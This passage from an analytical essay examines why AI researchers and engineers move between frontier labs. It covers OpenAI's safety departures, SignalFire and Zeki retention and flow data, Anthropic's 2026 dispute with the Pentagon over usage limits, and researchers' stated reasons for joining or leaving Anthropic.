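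Heidecke's departure became public days later. OpenAI had just merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model may catch problems sooner than a separate team that sees the model late. In their 2024 reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for testing models closely during development and for a "tight feedback loop" between safety and capabilities. The disadvantage of this arrangement is that the same manager is responsible for both progress and safety, so a researcher who thinks a launch should wait has no independent superior to turn to. We can't tell from job titles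 and reporting lines which effect was larger at OpenAI. The departures could also have had more ordinary causes. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who saw that summer's exits, which included business executives, as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

### Does leaving make the largest lab less careful?

If the people most worried about AI keep leaving OpenAI, those who remain will on average worry less, and they will decide how to build and release some of the most widely used models. The economist Albert Hirschman described a general form of this problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. An unhappy member of an organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and press for change ("voice"). Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

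Kokotajlo described a similar effect from the inside. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most of its staff think and on their incentives, so it is no surprise when AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race. Each departure leaves the remaining dissenters with fewer allies. By this reasoning, a cautious lab that recruits from a less cautious one may improve itself and still make the industry more dangerous.

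The argument depends on the leavers having some influence if they had stayed, and their experience at OpenAI gives reason to doubt that. Leike's team asked for the computing power it had been promised and did not get it. Robinson stayed for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left believing that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". People who quit are more likely than those who stay to think that raising concerns internally doesn't work, and those who won their arguments inside OpenAI had less reason to publicise them. But Leike and Robinson held senior positions and had tried for some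 time to influence the company from within.

Researchers who leave a lab can also speak more freely about it. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to a California state senator to dispute OpenAI's objections to the senator's AI safety bill, which they could hardly have done as employees. OpenAI changed its exit terms after former staff and reporters made them public, and everyone who has left since has benefited. Researchers who move to Anthropic can also publish methods that OpenAI is free to use.

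One more careful researcher probably makes less difference at a company that already has hundreds than at one where only a few remain, which favours staying at OpenAI. But a few people without a budget may accomplish nothing, and their presence can reassure outsiders who would otherwise ask harder questions. By 2026 Anthropic was also building some of the most capable models, so a researcher who moved there was still working where mistakes would be dangerous.

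OpenAI was holding back training when Robinson resigned in October 2026, after nearly all the departures in the table. This counts against the strongest version of the worry, that a lab that has lost its best-known safety researchers will never slow down. It doesn't show that the departures were harmless, because staff who had stayed, managers, governments or a frightening test result could each have caused the delay.

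## What the job-move data show

Only a few dozen safety researchers left OpenAI, so reporters could follow them individually. Thousands of less prominent engineers also move between the labs, and most evidence about them comes from firms that track job moves through online career profiles. The most often quoted count comes from SignalFire, an American venture capital firm.

### SignalFire's figures

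SignalFire reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. A flow ratio is the number of people who move from one lab to another divided by the number who move in the opposite direction.

SignalFire also compared retention rates, measured as the share of new hires still at the company two years later. Anthropic had the highest at 80%, followed by DeepMind at 78%, OpenAI at 67% and Meta at 64%. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Anthropic's figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune (2025) described it as the rate for people hired over the last two years, which can't be right because those people would not yet have reached the two-year mark.

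Anthropic had about 35 employees in March 2022, so its 80% rate is based on a small group. If that group contained 150 people (an invented figure), the two-point lead over DeepMind would amount to three people, and chance could shift the rate by about six points either way. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. But for many of the OpenAI hires, those two years included the board's attempt to fire Altman and the turmoil that followed.

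Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Meta also laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, and the retention rate does not distinguish dismissals from resignations.

All the retention figures come from profiles that people write themselves and are sometimes slow to update. Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in the summer of 2025. Jackson notes that neither had changed his public profile, so a count of profiles would still have placed both at Anthropic.

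SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in young companies that apply AI. It has no known stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and none of them is among the machine-learning companies on its *AI/ML Tools* page. But it has other reasons to publish striking numbers, since its reports advertise the database it uses to find investments and help its companies recruit. One of its partners also wrote *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) with an Anthropic head of recruiting. The article praises Anthropic's hiring methods and puts the acceptance rate for its technical job offers at 88%.

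In August 2025, SignalFire compared how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost. The ratios, which the Wall Street Journal reported and OODA Loop excerpted, were 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. A high ratio can mean that few people leave or that the company is growing fast, and SignalFire cautioned against expecting Meta and Google to grow like the younger firms. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), the study behind these ratios, left the newer AI labs out of its long-term retention figures because they had not existed long enough. It identified engineers by job titles such as software, infrastructure, data or machine-learning engineer, so it may have missed research scientists like Leike.

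### What neutral movement would look like

An 8-to-1 ratio sounds like a verdict on the two companies, but a fast-growing lab will take more people from a slower one than it gives back even if nobody prefers either. To see how much of the ratio growth can explain, suppose that moves depend only on how many people work at the lab they leave and how many people the other lab is hiring:

moves from A to B = *m* × (staff at A) × (hires by B)

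Here *m* is a constant that reflects how often engineers change labs at all. Dividing the moves from OpenAI to Anthropic by the moves in the other direction cancels *m* and leaves

flow ratio = (Anthropic's hires ÷ Anthropic's staff) ÷ (OpenAI's hires ÷ OpenAI's staff)

So under neutral movement the flow ratio equals the ratio of the two labs' hiring rates. Anything that makes a move equally hard in both directions, such as the distance between London and San Francisco, cancels out along with *m*.

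Suppose OpenAI has 3,000 staff and hires 1,500 people in a year, while Anthropic has 1,000 and hires 1,000 (the numbers are invented). OpenAI's hiring rate is 0.5 and Anthropic's is 1, so if movement were neutral, two people would go from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. If the actual ratio were 8 to 1, the difference in hiring rates would leave a factor of 4 unexplained.

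SignalFire's phrase "8 times more likely" could also mean that an OpenAI engineer's chance of moving to Anthropic is 8 times an Anthropic engineer's chance of moving to OpenAI. In the example, neutral movement would then give a ratio of 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or two-thirds, leaving a factor of 12 to explain. SignalFire has not published the underlying counts, but it calls the DeepMind figure a ratio, which fits a plain count of moves better.

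The labs' actual growth rates give a rough idea of the true benchmark. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks research and advanced-engineering staff. Zeki estimates that headcount in these roles has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7.

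At those rates, an Anthropic team of 100 grows to 252 in a year by hiring about 159 people and losing seven. Its average size over the year is 176, so its hiring rate is about 0.90. An OpenAI team of 100 grows to 197 by hiring about 118, a hiring rate of about 0.79. Neutral movement between them would produce a flow ratio of 1.1 to 1. SignalFire's much lower figures for engineers hired per engineer lost give the same result. By this estimate, growth explains very little of the 8-to-1 ratio and leaves a factor of about 7 unexplained.

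DeepMind is different because it has grown much more slowly. In the spring of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it hired only about two. Depending on which figure applies, neutral movement between DeepMind and Anthropic would give a ratio between 1.9 and 3.5. The observed ratio is nearly 11, which is 3 to 6 times as high. Anthropic's pull on DeepMind looks stronger than its pull on OpenAI in the raw figures, but weaker after allowing for growth.

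These estimates mix two firms' data and slightly different years, so they show only the rough size of what remains. They also assume that the labs recruit in similar ways. If Anthropic hires more of its engineers from rival labs, and OpenAI hires more of its engineers from big software companies, the flow ratio would rise even if no engineer cared which lab was more careful.

### What might explain the rest

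New employees seldom leave, partly because they have the most unvested shares to lose, so a lab full of recent arrivals loses few people to its rivals. SuanNi's *Anthropic's Talent Profile* describes a recruiter's analysis of 1,680 résumés of Anthropic engineers, whose median time at the company was ten months. Of these engineers, 53% had joined within the past year. But OpenAI's staff would be almost as new. At Zeki's growth rates, about 63% of Anthropic's technical staff and 60% of OpenAI's would have been there for less than a year, compared with between 23% and 43% at DeepMind. The share of staff who have been there long enough to think of leaving would therefore be about one and a half to two times as high at DeepMind as at the other two labs. That could account for a good part of what growth leaves unexplained at DeepMind.

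Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses on some AI researchers, which barred them from joining a rival for six to 12 months while DeepMind kept paying them. These clauses should reduce the number who go to Anthropic, so the 11-to-1 ratio might have been higher without them. They may also discourage Anthropic engineers from joining DeepMind, which would raise the ratio. Researchers who are being paid to wait out a non-compete may still list DeepMind as an employer, which would inflate its retention rate, perhaps by more than the two points that separate it from Anthropic. Non-competes can explain little about moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies are based in California, which generally does not enforce them.

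OpenAI's researchers had a financial reason to stay. Nolan cites reports that some of its top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. The company had offered retention bonuses of over $2 million, and $20 million or more in additional equity, to people Sutskever's new company was trying to recruit. The Miami Herald quotes estimates that a senior engineer at Anthropic received about $316,000 in salary and $247,000 in stock, while an engineer at OpenAI's L5 grade made around $1.15 million in total. The article concludes that if only money mattered, senior people would be moving to OpenAI.

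That conclusion doesn't account for how much the shares might later be worth. If Anthropic's stock rose to about three and a half times its value at the time of the grant while OpenAI's stayed flat, the Anthropic engineer would earn more. OpenAI's shares were rising too, but engineers who expected the smaller company to grow faster could have taken the lower offer out of self-interest. Anthropic did grow faster, and it overtook OpenAI in value in 2026.

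SignalFire's May 2025 report also suggested that engineers like to work for companies whose tools they use, and Claude had become popular with programmers by then. The report listed autonomy, flexible working, open intellectual debate and a career path that did not force people into management as other attractions, but it did not list safety. Two months later, the article that SignalFire wrote with a recruiter called Anthropic's mission its "strongest core differentiator", but the recruiter worked for Anthropic and specialised in hiring sales staff.

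Some evidence that values matter comes from people who turned down money. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered some AI researchers pay packages that reportedly reached $100 million. Amodei refused to match the offers, calling it unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He said on a podcast that several Anthropic employees had rejected Meta and that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which could not be bought. According to Jackson, at least two engineers accepted offers from Meta. Amodei didn't say how many people received offers, and those who refused may have thought their Anthropic shares would eventually be worth as much. Still, turning down a very large sum for similar work reveals something about a person's values.

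Values would also help explain why more of the ratio is left unexplained for OpenAI than for DeepMind. OpenAI's quarrels about safety were more public, and Anthropic was an obvious place to go for an engineer troubled by them. But Anthropic's founders and many of its early employees had worked at OpenAI, so they had friends there to recruit, and people often follow former colleagues whatever those colleagues think about AI risk.

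### Engineers in general, not safety researchers

SignalFire's flow ratios include everyone it counted as an engineer, whether they train models or build the billing system. Most of them probably did not choose their employer to reduce AI risk. BestHub, drawing on the recruiter's résumé analysis, reports that about 6% of Anthropic's younger engineers had taken part in an alignment fellowship, a training programme for people who want to do safety research, while 9% had come from trading firms such as Jane Street. These figures are second-hand and miss the many safety-minded people who never do a fellowship, but they do not suggest that the workforce is made up mainly of safety researchers.

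The ratio is much more likely to reflect Anthropic's appeal to a broad range of engineers than the moves of a safety-minded minority alone. Suppose safety-minded engineers made up a tenth of OpenAI's engineers and everyone else moved neutrally. To raise the total flow to Anthropic sevenfold, that tenth would have to leave for Anthropic at about 60 times the ordinary rate. If 1% of the other engineers left for Anthropic each year, about 60% of the safety-minded ones would have to do so, and hardly any would remain at OpenAI after three years.

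The ratio could also be high because few people left Anthropic for OpenAI. If six out of seven Anthropic engineers refused on principle to work for OpenAI, and the rest had no preference between the two, that alone would multiply the ratio by seven. This explanation is easier to believe because Anthropic screens for such principles. Every candidate has a culture interview, and the recruiter who spoke to SignalFire said the company would turn away even top candidates who did not share its mission. But the ratio alone cannot show whether it is high because many people join Anthropic or because few leave.

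The distinction matters for the argument about restraint. If Anthropic's engineers are unusually reluctant to leave for a faster rival, a lab that holds back might keep its staff without attracting many more. If Anthropic appeals to OpenAI's engineers because its products are successful and its shares are rising, restraint that damaged either would weaken the appeal that the 8-to-1 ratio measures.

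The ratio also doesn't show how many people moved. It would be 11 to 1 if 22 engineers left DeepMind for Anthropic and two went the other way, or if 1,100 left and 100 went the other way. So DeepMind can keep 78% of its recruits for two years even though nearly all the people who move between the two labs go to Anthropic.

### The picture in 2026

By December 2026, SignalFire's flow ratios were more than a year and a half old. Its next annual report, SignalFire (2026), contains no new flow ratios between labs and no new retention rates. Its main finding about frontier labs is that they now resemble ordinary large technology companies. Recruiting and personnel staff make up 9.2% of their employees, a larger share than at the established tech giants, and their sales and marketing departments are much like those at other companies.

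The best newer data are Zeki's, which Nolan published in August 2026. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies and exclude managers, interns and non-technical staff, so they represent the people who build frontier models better than SignalFire's data do. Zeki also relies on public information and may miss some people.

| Company | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, August 2025) | Research and advanced-engineering staff hired per leaver (Zeki) |
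|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire and Zeki rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. They define the jobs differently and may cover different months, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The exact ratios may therefore not be reliable enough to base an argument on.

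Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic was the most popular destination, but Meta, which had spent heavily on recruiting and had no particular reputation for caution, was close behind. If DeepMind's researchers were choosing mainly by how careful the next employer was, Meta should have attracted far fewer of them.

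Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Being frustrated at falling behind is nearly the opposite of wanting restraint. A former engineer added that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were "suddenly" building products for Google.

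Zeki's founder pointed out that the losses coincided with stricter rules on publishing. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, to keep useful results from competitors. Some of its researchers may have valued publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, and seen the embargo as equivalent to a pay cut. Although the embargo was commercial, it seems to have led some staff to leave, and a cautious lab that kept dangerous findings secret might meet the same resistance from researchers who wanted credit for their work.

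The best-known moves of 2026 went in several directions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had spent some years working on his own, joined Anthropic on 19 May, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). In June, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, according to Constantin's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). His AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed him.

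The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate* cites Karpathy and Jumper as evidence that "mission still moves people at the top". That may be true, but Anthropic had also been expanding into healthcare and science, where Jumper and his colleagues had made their names. The Next Web (2026) also gave a financial reason. Anthropic and OpenAI were about to go public, and Google, already worth trillions, could not easily offer the same chance of a large gain. That reason applies equally to Shazeer, who chose OpenAI. None of the three was known mainly for safety work.

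Others started their own companies instead of joining another large lab. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google and was chief scientist of its AI lab, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Researchers this prominent can have computing power and control without working for a frontier lab, so the speed or caution of the existing labs may not matter much to them.

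### Recruits who come for the money

Amodei reportedly worried that people were joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, and the company's hiring soon reflected that worry. In August 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic now asked candidates a blunt question about money in interviews. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, candidates were asked what they would do if the company's stock fell to zero.

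The question is a weak filter, because a candidate who wants the shares can easily guess the right answer and loses nothing by giving it. Lower pay might deter such candidates, but Anthropic could not use it as a filter in 2026, since the expected rise in its share price made its offers very valuable whatever salary it set. The company could therefore learn less about its recruits from their acceptance as it became more successful.

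Researchers' beliefs about AI can give them a reason to seek more money. Axios found that some researchers expected AI to take over much of their work and wanted to earn as much as possible before their skills lost value. A researcher alarmed by how fast the technology is moving might therefore choose the employer with the most promising stock.

The worry continued after the stock market listing in November. On 1 December, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei wanted new employees to focus on more than money.

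If his worry is justified, it also affects how to read the retention figures. SignalFire's 80% rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was small and its shares might have become worthless. Those who joined in the year before the listing had a much stronger financial reason to come, and they now far outnumber the early staff. We can learn almost nothing from SignalFire's rate about how many of them would stay if the company gave up revenue for safety and its share price fell. The motives of people who join after the listing may be easier to interpret, because they receive shares at the market price and can no longer expect the jump in value that a listing might bring.

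## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic risked a large amount of revenue by refusing to lift two limits on how the US military could use Claude. Until then, its reputation for caution had rested mostly on promises, safety research and the delayed release of the first Claude. The refusal was public and happened on a known date, so it is easier to look for people who changed jobs because of it.

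### The terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department demanded that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills people without human oversight. Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that by mid-February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to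 accept similar terms.

Anthropic's policy already allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, so the company was not refusing military work in general. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. A researcher who objects to any military use of AI would have had little reason to admire this position.

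Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was over who could forbid these uses. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, because the company could neither see what the military asked Claude nor shut down a model once the military had it.

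### What the government did

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

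The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies, including the Treasury, stopped using Claude within days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. MeriTalk explained that, in practice, Anthropic lost access to Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could still use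 Claude outside their Pentagon work.

The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California ruling remained in effect.

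The Pentagon had meanwhile been replacing Claude, under a plan that Vincent (2026) described in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including for the intelligence analysis it ran through a system called Maven, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

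### What the refusal cost

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company told the district court that the full set of measures would cause much larger losses, eliminating 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the department and reducing its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) put the cost of a lasting blacklisting at tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years.

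Anthropic's estimates of the harm it faced are probably high, because it had to persuade the court that the harm was serious. The March injunction also prevented much of that harm. A separate, later 20-day clash with the administration, which took Anthropic's newest models offline, began with a security warning from Amazon, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

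About three months after the refusal, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value, and in November it went public. The $200 million agreement it lost comes to about $38,000 in revenue for each of the 5,300 people who worked there by then, less than a thousandth of the average employee's $44 million in shares. The cost of restraint to each employee, *k* in the choice rule, turned out to be small.

Nobody could have known that on 27 February. Anyone who joined Anthropic in the four weeks before the injunction took a real financial risk, because the company might have lost every customer and supplier that also worked for the military. People who joined in the summer, when the injunction was in place and a stock market listing was on the way, took a much smaller risk.

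### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this would work only as long as each company did not know where the others stood. They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

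More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that about half of the signers had given their names when the total passed 450. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost a thousand.

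Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so by the 28 February count about 0.3% of Google's staff and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's had signed. Most Google employees don't work on AI, so the share among its AI researchers was presumably higher. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on its Gemini models. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

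In Hirschman's terms, these employees chose voice over exit. If they had succeeded, their employers would have matched Anthropic on this point, and anyone who cared about it would have had less reason to move to Anthropic.

OpenAI was already close to a deal when the letter appeared. Altman called Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and they had a rough framework within a day, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to build in technical guardrails. It also argued that supplying its models only through the cloud ruled out autonomous weapons, because those would need models running on the device itself. Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and thought it inadequate. Earlier that week, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

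Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. According to WrittenlyHub, an alignment researcher and a research scientist at OpenAI publicly criticised the agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs supporting Anthropic's lawsuits, in a personal capacity. But on 1 May both companies were among seven that signed agreements to put their models on the military's classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

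### Signatures and job moves

From then on, the signers worked for companies that had taken business the government had excluded Anthropic from. Those who felt strongly enough could try to move to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Moving would have been a much bigger sacrifice than signing, which they could do anonymously while keeping their jobs and unvested shares.

The signatures don't show how many people moved, and the departures described in earlier sections provide only hints. Three of the safety staff in the table of OpenAI departures (Heidecke, Achiam and Robinson) left after the company made its agreement, but none is known to have given the agreement as a reason. The best-known moves of 2026 add little evidence. Karpathy was not leaving a lab that had accepted the terms, Jumper may have come for the science, and Dean did not go to Anthropic.

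Neither the few prominent cases nor Zeki's figures on moves from DeepMind to Anthropic show how many other people changed jobs over the Pentagon's terms. About half of the year Zeki's figures cover came before the dispute, and the DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures.

A better test would follow the signers who gave their names and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. If the signers were no more likely to join Anthropic over the next year, their sympathy probably had little effect on where they worked. If they were more likely to join, the refusal might be the reason, although they may already have liked Anthropic better.

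The refusal may have mattered more for Anthropic's existing staff. The company told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic was a party to the lawsuit, but its claim fits Besley and Ghatak's warning about mission drift.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Anthropic's own researchers also "complicated" the company's efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. Curi doesn't say what they objected to or whether anyone threatened to resign. If the report is right, a lab that attracts researchers through restraint may find it hard to loosen that restraint later, because those researchers will resist. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives across the industry have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

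### Limits on use and limits on pace

Anthropic's researchers gave up nothing in their own work. The two limits applied to what one customer could do with a finished model. They did not delay training, take computing power from experiments or stop anyone from publishing. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

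A restraint on use bars customers from using a model in certain ways, while a restraint on pace delays the model's training or release. In the choice rule, either may reduce an employee's expected equity, but a restraint on pace can also reduce the value of the work. Suppose a capability researcher would give up $100,000 a year to work for a lab that refuses to take part in mass surveillance, and the same amount to work for one that stops training more powerful models (the numbers are invented). If the surveillance limit costs her $40,000 a year in expected equity, she values the lab $60,000 more. If the halt in training costs her $400,000 in equity and ends experiments she values at $500,000, she values the lab $800,000 less. She might well join a lab because it refused the Pentagon's terms and then leave if it stopped training.

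The two kinds of restraint also appeal to different people. Someone may oppose mass surveillance to protect civil liberties without believing that developers could lose control of AI. Someone who does fear losing control may care much more about how fast the labs train new models than about military contracts. Some signers may also have objected to how the administration treated a company that criticised it. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many safety-minded researchers work at Google and OpenAI, and to support for slower development, which more than 1,000 AI workers endorsed in the later Pacing the Frontier statement. Researchers who think the American military needs the best available AI may have seen the refusal as a reason to avoid Anthropic.

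Restricting how a model is used can also slow a lab's work if the lost revenue would have paid for computing power. Hegseth's order might have slowed Anthropic more directly, because it covered any supplier of computing power that also worked for the military. If the order had stood, Anthropic's researchers could have lost money and been unable to run some experiments. The injunction came within a month, so they never had to decide whether to stay under those conditions.

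## Joining and leaving Anthropic over safety

Anthropic's reputation for caution attracts people who worry about AI risk, but some of them later decide the company isn't cautious enough. Several have publicly explained why they joined or left, which reveals more about their motives than a count of job moves can.

### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining

At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and AI risk, for a job at Anthropic. He had worked at the foundation for almost seven years and had led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he would help write Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave.

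Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that joining Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he was not confident. He thought the work suited his background, and after years of writing about frontier labs from a distance, he wanted to see one up close. He took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He answered that a model could also do great harm by following badly written instructions, and that the constitution might affect other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

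He could have found much the same work at a less careful lab, but he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. Under the choice rule, the work attracted him to a frontier lab, and caution helped him choose Anthropic.

He thought the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He knew of no adequate plan, at Anthropic or anywhere else, for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try. The only justification he found viable was that someone else would build it anyway.

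Carlsmith spends much of the post answering people who think safety-minded researchers should stay out of AI companies. Some of them argue that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race. Carlsmith thought it probably did more good, since a frontier lab can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and argue for regulation with some authority, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also thought a person could do good work inside a harmful organisation, although he granted that employees tend by default to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing.

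Other critics want safety-minded people to concentrate on restraining AI development from outside the companies, because the companies will resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but argued that its main purpose is to give safety researchers more time, and that somebody has to do the research. He added that people inside a lab can support the case for restraint by sharing evidence that the models are dangerous.

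Carlsmith had less to say to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He accepted that this concentration could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and that he was making the problem worse by joining.

He also took steps to protect his independence. Anthropic agreed that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or to see his shares lose their value. A reader asked why he should accept shares at all, since he would have influence over safety judgements and might have to conclude that further training was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their own decisions, and that colleagues and social circles distort judgement far more. If so, his financial planning won't do much to keep his judgement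 independent.

Carlsmith's move is good evidence that a reputation for caution helps a frontier lab recruit people who have strong doubts about all such labs. It is weak evidence about competition between labs, because he came from a foundation rather than a rival lab. His support was conditional. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

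### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from early 2025, Landymore reported in Futurism. He studied why AI models flatter their users and developed defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. His last day was 9 February 2026.

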